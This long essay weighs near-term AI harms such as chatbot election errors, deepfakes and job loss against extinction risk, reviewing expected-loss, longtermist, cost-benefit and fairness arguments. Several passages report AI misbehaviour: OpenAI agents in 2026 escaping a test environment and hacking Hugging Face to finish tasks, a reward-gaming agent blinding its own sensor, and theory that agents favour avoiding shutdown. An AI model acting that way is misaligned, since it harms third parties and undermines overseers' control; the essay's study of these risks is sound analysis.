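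States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no verifiable errors (0%) in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search early that year. The error rates had been 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. But the test used routine questions, mostly about three states, and counted omissions separately. When asked who was running for governor, for instance, ChatGPT left out at least one candidate 88.9% of the time.

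de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, published a test whose results are easier to interpret. They put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to six chatbots, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 12% of the answers were wrong or outdated, close to the nonprofit's figure. Another 16% were correct as far as they went but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Because they chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, the national error rate may be lower.

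The same chatbots handled political falsehoods well. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked them leading questions based on false or misleading claims, about topics such as rigged voting machines, no chatbot endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time in English. Chatbots therefore seem more likely to give voters a wrong date than to endorse a conspiracy theory.

Many people are exposed to such mistakes. States United cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots and 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. But none of these tests measured whether voters believed a wrong answer, checked it elsewhere or failed to vote because of it. The harm would also be hard to notice, because election officials may never learn of a wrong answer in a private chat, whereas some reader would probably complain if a newspaper printed the wrong deadline.

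### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage even when they fool nobody, because they make genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance her mayor takes bribes. If he does, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will come out. If he does not, there is a 1% chance that somebody will circulate a convincing fake. If a video appears, the probability that he is guilty rises to about 93% (0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01)).

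Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that an innocent mayor has a 20% chance of facing one. The same video then raises the probability of guilt to only about 38%. The resident is right to be less certain, but her caution benefits a corrupt mayor. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the theory, false denials become more persuasive as the public learns how realistic deepfakes are.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a denial that the researchers had written. In one version the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other he blamed his opponents for spreading lies. The control group saw no response.

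When participants had read about the scandal, the two denials raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support him fell from 44% to 32–34%. A false claim of misinformation also worked better than an apology. In another experiment by the same researchers, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

Denials mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. The exception was an experiment just after the 2022 elections, in which blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The overall result was reassuring at the time, but AI video was much less convincing then, and people may now be more willing to believe that a real recording is fake. The experiments need repeating with viewers who are used to AI video.

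Participants' opposition to the politician fell, but their belief in the scandal did not consistently fall with it. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some supporters welcome any excuse to stay loyal, or like a politician who attacks the media. The evidence on behaviour is weak because participants only said what they would do, and the politicians were no longer active. Willingness to donate, the most costly kind of support in the survey, rose less than the other kinds.

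### Are these fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small, active group, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, does most of the reading and already has all the false stories it wants. Attention is finite, so a larger supply would mostly go unread.

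They think better fakes would make little difference for a similar reason. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes, and AI can also help journalists. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before it helped misinformation more overall. They also doubt that personalised messages will achieve much, because persuading people is difficult and reaching them is the main obstacle. Politicians were already exploiting the liar's dividend, by dismissing true evidence as fake, long before AI, and a voter's party loyalty probably matters more than the technology. Simon and Altay later applied the argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

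Some of the newer evidence supports them. Deezer's figures show that a large supply of AI-generated music can go almost unheard, at least when a platform filters it. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

Their doubts about persuasion have held up less well. Much of their evidence concerned political advertising, which people can easily ignore. They mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as speculative. The experiments since then show that chatbots can change opinions considerably in a single conversation, without first forming a relationship. Their point about reaching people still stands, because a chatbot has no effect on someone who does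 not reply.

The argument from demand does not apply to chatbot errors. Someone who asks for a registration deadline wants the correct date but may get a false one. Simon and colleagues left such errors out of their analysis because the errors varied so much between models, and because they saw no clear way for the errors to spread and endanger society. They expected newer models to make fewer mistakes, and the improvement that States United measured fits that expectation. But far more people rely on chatbots now than in 2023, so even a lower error rate could mislead more of them.

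They also limit their conclusion to wealthy democracies with strong media, where they credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare. If AI weakened those professions, or the public's trust in them, one of the main reasons for optimism would disappear.

### Why losing shared facts could be worse than many false beliefs

A society can tolerate many mistakes if people agree on how to correct them, for instance by a recount, a trial or a repeated experiment. An election office can correct voters who have the wrong date for an election, but not if they distrust the office itself. This kind of distrust does more harm than any single false belief because it prevents other false beliefs from being corrected.

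Elections depend on the losers believing the count. Schiff and colleagues blame political misinformation for the violence that followed the 2020 American election. They also describe an unsuccessful coup in Gabon, set off partly by an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake. The allegation had this effect without being proven, because many people had no source they all trusted to check it.

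Courts face a similar difficulty with recordings. According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers resisted the use of Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars by suggesting that the recordings might be deepfakes. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors accused of bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021, said that evidence against him might be AI-generated. If parties can cast doubt on any recording, judges need experts to authenticate it, and trials become slower and more expensive, which favours whoever can afford a longer trial.

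Scientists rely on thousands of results they have no time to check. One fabricated paper may waste a few months of a research team's time. If fabricated papers became common and hard to recognise, researchers might trust only results from people they knew and ignore good work by strangers.

In emergencies there may be no time to correct false information. An evacuation works only if most people believe the warning within hours, and in an epidemic people who reject sound advice can infect those who follow it. A public that cannot agree on whether a danger is real will also struggle to respond to larger threats, so impaired public judgement may be an existential risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

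There is little evidence so far that AI is causing such a general loss of trust. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a single false denial did not generally reduce trust in the media, although a survey with one denial is a poor test of what years of them might do. Some attempts to protect the public could make matters worse. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a warning about AI-generated information lowered people's trust in all such information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, whereas correcting the article's specific claims afterwards did.

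## The expected-loss argument for putting extinction first

People who put extinction first argue that even a small chance of losing everyone outweighs a far more probable but limited harm. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is not negligible.
2. Extinction would be an immense loss, and nobody could reverse it.
3. People can make it less likely by working on the problem now.
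4. Preventing it therefore deserves priority over reducing near-term harms.

The first two premises together give the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

A 1% chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people is an expected loss of ten lives. An insurer with thousands of similar policies will pay out close to the expected amount. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the expected loss from extinction is a way to rank it against other risks, not a forecast.

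### A worked example

This illustrative comparison counts only people now alive and measures both harms in years of life. Suppose AI displaces 10 million workers and each loses 1.5 years of life, the upper end of Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate for men who lost long-held jobs at 40. The total loss would be 15 million life-years. In an extinction, the world's 8.2 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 328 billion life-years in total.

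If the job losses are certain, the two expected losses are equal when *p* × 328 billion = 15 million, which makes *p* about 0.005%, or roughly 1 in 22,000. Above that probability, extinction has the larger expected loss. If AI displaced a billion workers, a hundred times as many, the break-even probability would rise only to about 0.5%.

The example leaves out lost income and dignity. If losing pay, status and purpose were as bad for each displaced worker as losing another ten years of life, the break-even probability would be about 0.035%, which is still small.

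More seriously, the argument omits how much each unit of effort lowers each risk. A project's benefit is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability, so even a huge expected loss doesn't justify spending that would achieve nothing. If a $1 billion retraining programme spared one in ten of the displaced workers, saving 1.5 million life-years, then $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.0005 percentage points (1 in 220,000) to do as much good for people now alive. Economists could test the retraining programme by comparing workers who joined with those who did not. Nobody can run such a trial on extinction, so the third premise rests on judgement even more than the first does.

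### Adding future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) also considered what extinction would mean for people already alive. It would cut about 40 years from each life, a loss he placed "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone who cares only about existing people should treat extinction as very important, but not as more important than everything else combined.

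His main argument also counts people who could live later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, there would be room for 10^23. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades in settling those stars matters far less than the chance of never getting there. This holds even though every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

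*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) develops this into a general view. Longtermism holds that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. The strong version holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Most effects of an action probably fade or become unpredictable within a century, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states last once the world has entered them. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by a superintelligence might be another, so an action that changes the chance of entering such a state has effects that do not fade.

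They compare what $100 can achieve. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a relative 1%. That lowers the probability by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They then multiply this reduction by three estimates of the number of future people. The lowest, 10^14, is based on humanity staying on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives per century.

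| Lives saved per $100, according to Greaves and MacAskill | 10^14 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |

If there will be 10^14 future people, pandemic preparedness and asteroid detection do less good per dollar than bednets. Only AI safety does more, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness.

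Their conclusion also depends heavily on counting future people. Under the same assumptions, but counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 82,000 lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on bednets saves 250,000. The order reverses if the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite. The $1 billion spent on AI safety would then save about 4 million living people in expectation, provided it still eliminated 1% of the risk. So someone who gives no weight to future generations can still favour AI safety over bednets, but needs a higher estimate than theirs of the risk or of how much the money would reduce it.

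How much future people add to the expected loss depends on how long humanity would last after surviving AI. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of centuries humanity completes is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is nine if *r* is 10%. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the number to ten. The gain is one century whatever *r* is, or about ten billion lives if the population stays near its present size. With a constant 10% risk, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about 0.1 lives per $100. That is four times as many as bednets save, but a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure for AI safety.

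The benefit is astronomical only if the risk falls to a very low level and stays there after a dangerous period, which writers on the subject call the "time of perils". Settling other planets might lower the risk in this way, and so might a well-aligned superintelligence that guarded against other threats. But this lasting fall in risk is an extra premise, and evidence that the present century is dangerous doesn't support it.

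### Tiny chances and arbitrary numbers

When the stakes are large enough, a tiny probability can dominate every decision. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward tomorrow. You hardly believe him, but if the promised reward is big enough, the expected gain from handing over the wallet exceeds the value of its contents. Greaves and MacAskill give a more sober case, a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

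They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and offer two replies. The first is that rejecting such gambles also creates problems. Suppose a person is offered a long series of bets, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a much larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends in a bet that almost nobody would accept. To avoid that last bet, the person must at some step refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds.

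Their second reply is that the probabilities are not that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 100,000, ten times the cycling risk. The reply is weaker for an individual donor, because giving $10,000 towards that billion lowers the probability by only about one in ten billion.

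Critics can also object that the inputs are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if the future holds only 10^14 people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on reducing the risk saves just 0.001 lives, fewer than the same sum spent on bednets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that the matter is contentious. Their argument also adds up benefits across enormous numbers of people, which some moral views forbid on grounds of fairness, as Heikkinen (2022) argues in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*.

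### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to the far future. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because a government that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this for long. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live in isolation and train to rebuild civilisation.

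Shulman and Thornley instead use the test that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest figure and $11.8 million as its main one.

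"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars together, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It proposes measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes they would lower the probability of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

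The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest part of this calculation. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find a 0.5-point reduction more realistic. With their other assumptions unchanged, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error, but not much. With the 0.5-point reduction, their main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be 20 times the costs.

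Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, and AI safety and governance would get $10 billion at most. The AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate of 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion, the reduction would be more than six times that large. The case for spending some public money on AI safety is therefore strong even with fairly pessimistic assumptions.

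Shulman and Thornley show that AI safety deserves a place in the budget, but it does not follow that preventing extinction should come first. A measure passes the American cost-benefit test if it saves a life for less than $7 million, far more than the $4,000 it takes to save one with bednets. Programmes for displaced workers or against election misinformation might pass too, and a government that had to choose among them would need to compare their returns. Putting AI safety first would require either better evidence about what the money achieves or some concern for future generations.

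### Weighing extinction against the benefits of AI

Lowering the risk from AI may also mean giving up some of its potential benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses an economic model to examine how long people should keep using advanced AI if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones estimates the ratio at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, the ratio rises, because they have more to lose and need further goods less. If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v* this ratio, people should stop using AI when

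*v* = *g* / *δ*

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The ratio then takes 40 years to reach 10. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and humanity faces a one-in-three risk of extinction.

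Jones also tries utility functions in which wellbeing has an upper limit. A parameter called risk aversion sets how sharply the value of extra consumption falls. When risk aversion is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the ratio's starting value of 6.

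In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. With risk aversion of 2, faster growth is worth a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because there is a ceiling on how much consumption can add to wellbeing. But if AI also halved death rates and so doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a risk of up to 29% would be worth taking. Longer lives offset the risk of death directly, and the ceiling on consumption's benefits does not limit their value.

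Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it above 90% if AI halves death rates, because every later generation would live longer too. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to want fast progress, because those people will otherwise die of old age before the benefits arrive.

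These results undermine the rule of always minimising extinction risk, but they do not show that racing ahead is wise. Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration. His models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many would disagree. The models also leave out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that option and allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

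### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a later paper, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. It starts from the usual American value of about $10 million per life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

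In his main scenario, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations. If people valued a future population the size of the present one, the best share would be 29.5%.

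Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main scenario were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be best to spend nothing, even though all of humanity would still be at stake.

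Greaves and MacAskill thought the same 0.1% probability was high enough to justify AI safety work. They differ from Jones partly because his main scenario leaves out future people, and partly over how much the first projects can achieve. They assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, while in Jones's main scenario the first $1 billion removes only about a thousandth of one percent. If there are a few cheap and effective projects, such as better tests for whether a system is deceiving its developers, his model would not account for them and could imply that spending nothing is best when spending a little would be worthwhile.

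The same uncertainty makes his larger numbers hard to act on. Spending 15.8% of American output, which is around $28 trillion a year, would mean spending more than $4 trillion. No one has a list of safety projects that could use so much money well, and a government that tried to spend it would take workers and computers away from other things people need. The model is more useful for showing that the size of the risk matters, and so does how far money can reduce it.

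### Is an AI takeover likely enough to matter?

All these calculations need a probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an AI reach almost any goal, but denies that this shows what AI systems will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that AI systems will probably want power so badly that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

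Thorstad argues that examples of misaligned systems do not show this. In one experiment, a simple agent earned rewards when it could see no unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Such mistakes are easy to make when designers must write a goal as a formula. Modern language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are much better at interpreting what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

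A good answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a system will behave when it has a task to finish and the means to do harm. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Still, breaking into a website is far from seizing control of the world, and Thorstad is right that connecting the two requires an argument.

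Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified environments, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes make it better to keep options open than to close them. Switching an agent off leaves it with no options, so most reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that training does not pick values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her across, but this does not make a decently raised person likely to harm her.

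Thorstad's second objection is that, by the same reasoning, designers could trick most agents into harmless behavior. Instead of an off switch, they could offer an agent a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it could move between but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' way of counting options, most agents would choose to enter this set. If a clever agent would recognize the trick and avoid it, counting options is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

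Thorstad shows that some leading arguments are incomplete, but not that takeover is impossible or even very unlikely. If his criticism persuaded someone to lower the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss from extinction in the worked example would still be more than 20 times that from the displacement of 10 million workers. In Jones's main scenario, however, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI takeover make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

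The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many patients for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts take more care to avoid false convictions than false acquittals, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In each case, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be. With extinction at stake, Price puts the heavier burden on those who say there is nothing to worry about, and thinks they need much more than doubt to set the risk aside.

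Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at its booster rocket supplier had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk closer to that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

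One objection is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to go on either. He argues that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He takes Pascal's mugging more seriously, because if we had to avoid every action with even a tiny chance of catastrophe, almost anything could be forbidden. But he considers it irrelevant here, since many AI experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. This reply depends on those experts knowing what they are talking about, and the comparison with *Challenger* somewhat overstates their expertise, because the engineers were predicting the failure of a part they had designed and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

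Price's principle supports studying the risk, but it does not determine how much to spend or what to give up. If the probability of extinction were 0.1%, it would be ten thousand times his aviation limit, and ignoring it would be reckless. That probability would easily justify a research programme on whether advanced AI systems seek power, and the results could raise or lower the estimate. Price wants the same community of researchers and regulators to deal with present harms at the same time.

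## Arguments for giving present harms priority

A near-term harm can be serious without being more urgent than the risk of extinction. Evidence about the harm alone, such as the lost earnings and early deaths that followed layoffs in Pennsylvania, can show that it is serious. An argument for putting it first also needs a comparison, either of how much good the next million dollars would do on each problem or of what society owes the people affected.

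Much writing about present harms argues that they are serious without comparing them with existential risk. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), which Branko Marcetic wrote during the debate over whether AI would kill everyone, describes AI-assisted targeting in war and students who let chatbots think for them. Marcetic does not deny that superintelligence could be dangerous, but thinks the debate about it largely misses the point. The harms he lists would be just as bad whether the probability of extinction were zero or 10%, so listing them doesn't show which problem deserves priority. Arguments from evidence, fairness, practicability and human frailty do try to compare the two problems.

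### Evidence

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the argument from evidence at length. It has three premises:

1. Researchers have documented the near-term harms of AI.
2. Nobody has observed the steps that would lead to an AI takeover.
3. Society should deal with demonstrated risks before speculative ones.

El Louadi identifies the missing steps as an intelligence explosion, strategic awareness in AI systems, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 as a runaway process of improvement that would start once a machine could design better machines. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that no example had appeared in the sixty years since, that performance had risen smoothly as developers used more computing power, and that progress was becoming more expensive. Yearly spending on AI research and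 development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The exam scores are weak evidence of a slowdown, because nobody can score above 100% and the best models were already near the top. A superintelligence could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, since one built through steady, expensive engineering could be just as hard to control. Some of the harms El Louadi calls "observable" rest partly on forecasts. For job displacement, he gives a figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is an estimate of what could happen and far larger than any loss economists have measured.

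The events of 2026 undermined other parts of his case. He called current models "narrow", but by then general-purpose models could out-argue champion debaters. He also wrote, without citing a measurement, that catastrophic failures were becoming much rarer every year. He described models' tendency to flatter users as the opposite of the ruthless pursuit of goals that Bostrom feared. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was evidence against these claims. Hugging Face's chief executive called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

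OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concluded that the company's models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Sam Altman then told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. OpenAI had paused training one model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

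None of this is lethal or incurable misalignment, but breaking into another company to finish a task is a small case of the behaviour El Louadi thought was absent. This matters to his argument because he says the long absence of such evidence should make people more sceptical, as Bayes' rule requires. How much more sceptical they should be depends on how likely the absence would have been if the danger were real.

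Suppose someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that advanced AI would be lethally misaligned. Even if it would be, there might have been a 95% chance of seeing no clear warning before anyone built it. Seeing none would then lower the estimate only to about 9.5% (0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9)). If there had instead been a 50% chance of a clear warning by 2025, seeing none by then would lower the estimate to about 5%. But anyone who makes the second assumption must also raise their estimate when a warning appears, as one did in July 2026.

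A more cautious version of the argument is that people should watch for warning signs and prioritize extinction risk only when those signs appear. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, run power plants and make chips. They think a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive until machines could do all of this, and that the long transition to a fully automated economy would give people many chances to intervene. Governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another warning sign.

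Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might pass these checkpoints without permission. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people or persuade them to help. Waiting for signs is reasonable if people can recognise them and respond before the danger arrives. OpenAI's pauses show that a warning can prompt a response, but they were voluntary, and a competitor could choose not to pause.

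### Fairness

Suppose AI translation saves 10,000 customers $10 a year each and costs one translator her $40,000 salary. Together the customers gain $100,000, so a simple cost-benefit calculation favours the change. The translator can object that she is losing her livelihood so that other people can each save the price of a lunch. The argument from fairness extends her objection to spending on existential risk:

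1. Near-term harms impose heavy losses on particular people who receive little of the gain.
2. Society must be able to justify its choices to each person, and small benefits to many others do not justify a heavy loss to one.
3. Work on existential risk gives each person only a tiny benefit.
4. Society should therefore help the people who face heavy losses first.

The second premise comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran explains two limits on reasonable rejection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A person can complain only about what a principle does to her, not about its effect on total welfare. And a decision-maker must compare complaints one by one, without adding them up. It would therefore be wrong to let one person die to cure any number of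 headaches, because no single person suffers all the headaches.

A complete ban on adding up harms across people also has odd results. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) notes that it would keep us from saying that sparing a million people a broken leg matters more than sparing one person two broken legs. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a compromise called limited aggregation, which adds up only those claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one from death, but preventing very minor harms never can, however many people they affect.

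Voorhoeve decides which claims count by considering what people may refuse to do for each other. You may refuse to give up your life to save a stranger, but you may not refuse to put up with a sore throat to save one, so a sore throat is too small a complaint to weigh against a death.

#### A test case

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, the government can either save 1,000 displaced workers from certain ruin or lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If each death takes away 40 years of life, and ruin is as bad for a worker as losing ten, lowering the risk would save 1,000 lives, or 40,000 years, in expectation, while helping the workers would save the equivalent of 10,000 years. But each worker stands to lose the equivalent of ten years, and the reduction in risk is worth only about three and a half hours of life to any one person.

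In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that limited aggregation gives the same answer as comparing people one by one. It would be wrong to leave a child choking to avoid the tiny risk of dying while crossing the road to help, so a tiny risk of death cannot count against a grave and certain harm. In her own example, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill 100 million people. Halving the risk saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran thinks he must treat the patients. The catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none of them, so he cannot tell the patients that he expects to save other people instead. *On Limited Aggregation* describes a similar view held by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who would not add up many people's low risks of death to outweigh one person's certain, serious harm.

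Francis disagrees. Suppose a lottery will kill exactly 800 of New York's eight million people, and you can save either those 800 or one Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces only a 1-in-10,000 risk, but it would surely be wrong to save the Californian. So small risks of death must count against certain death. Francis then argues that one New Yorker's claim cannot become weaker just because her neighbours will die if she does. If there is instead a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million die, their claims still count, and protecting them takes precedence over saving 100 people from certain death.

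On Francis's view, the size of the possible harm determines whether a claim counts, and the harm's probability determines how much weight the claim gets. One uncomfortable result is that it can be right to prevent migraines for everyone in a large state rather than the death of one person who will be chosen by lottery, because no individual faces more than a tiny risk of dying. Francis accepts this and compares it to driving to a pharmacy for aspirin, which people do even though it slightly endangers pedestrians.

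The answers also depend on how much the government can lower the risk. The table adds a case in which the risk falls by 1 in 20.

| Way of comparing | Risk of death falls by 1 in 100,000 | Risk of death falls by 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all expected losses | Lower the risk | Lower the risk |
| Compare people one by one | Help the workers | Help the workers |
| Limited aggregation, as Curran applies it | Help the workers | Probably lower the risk |
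| Limited aggregation, as Francis applies it | Lower the risk | Lower the risk |

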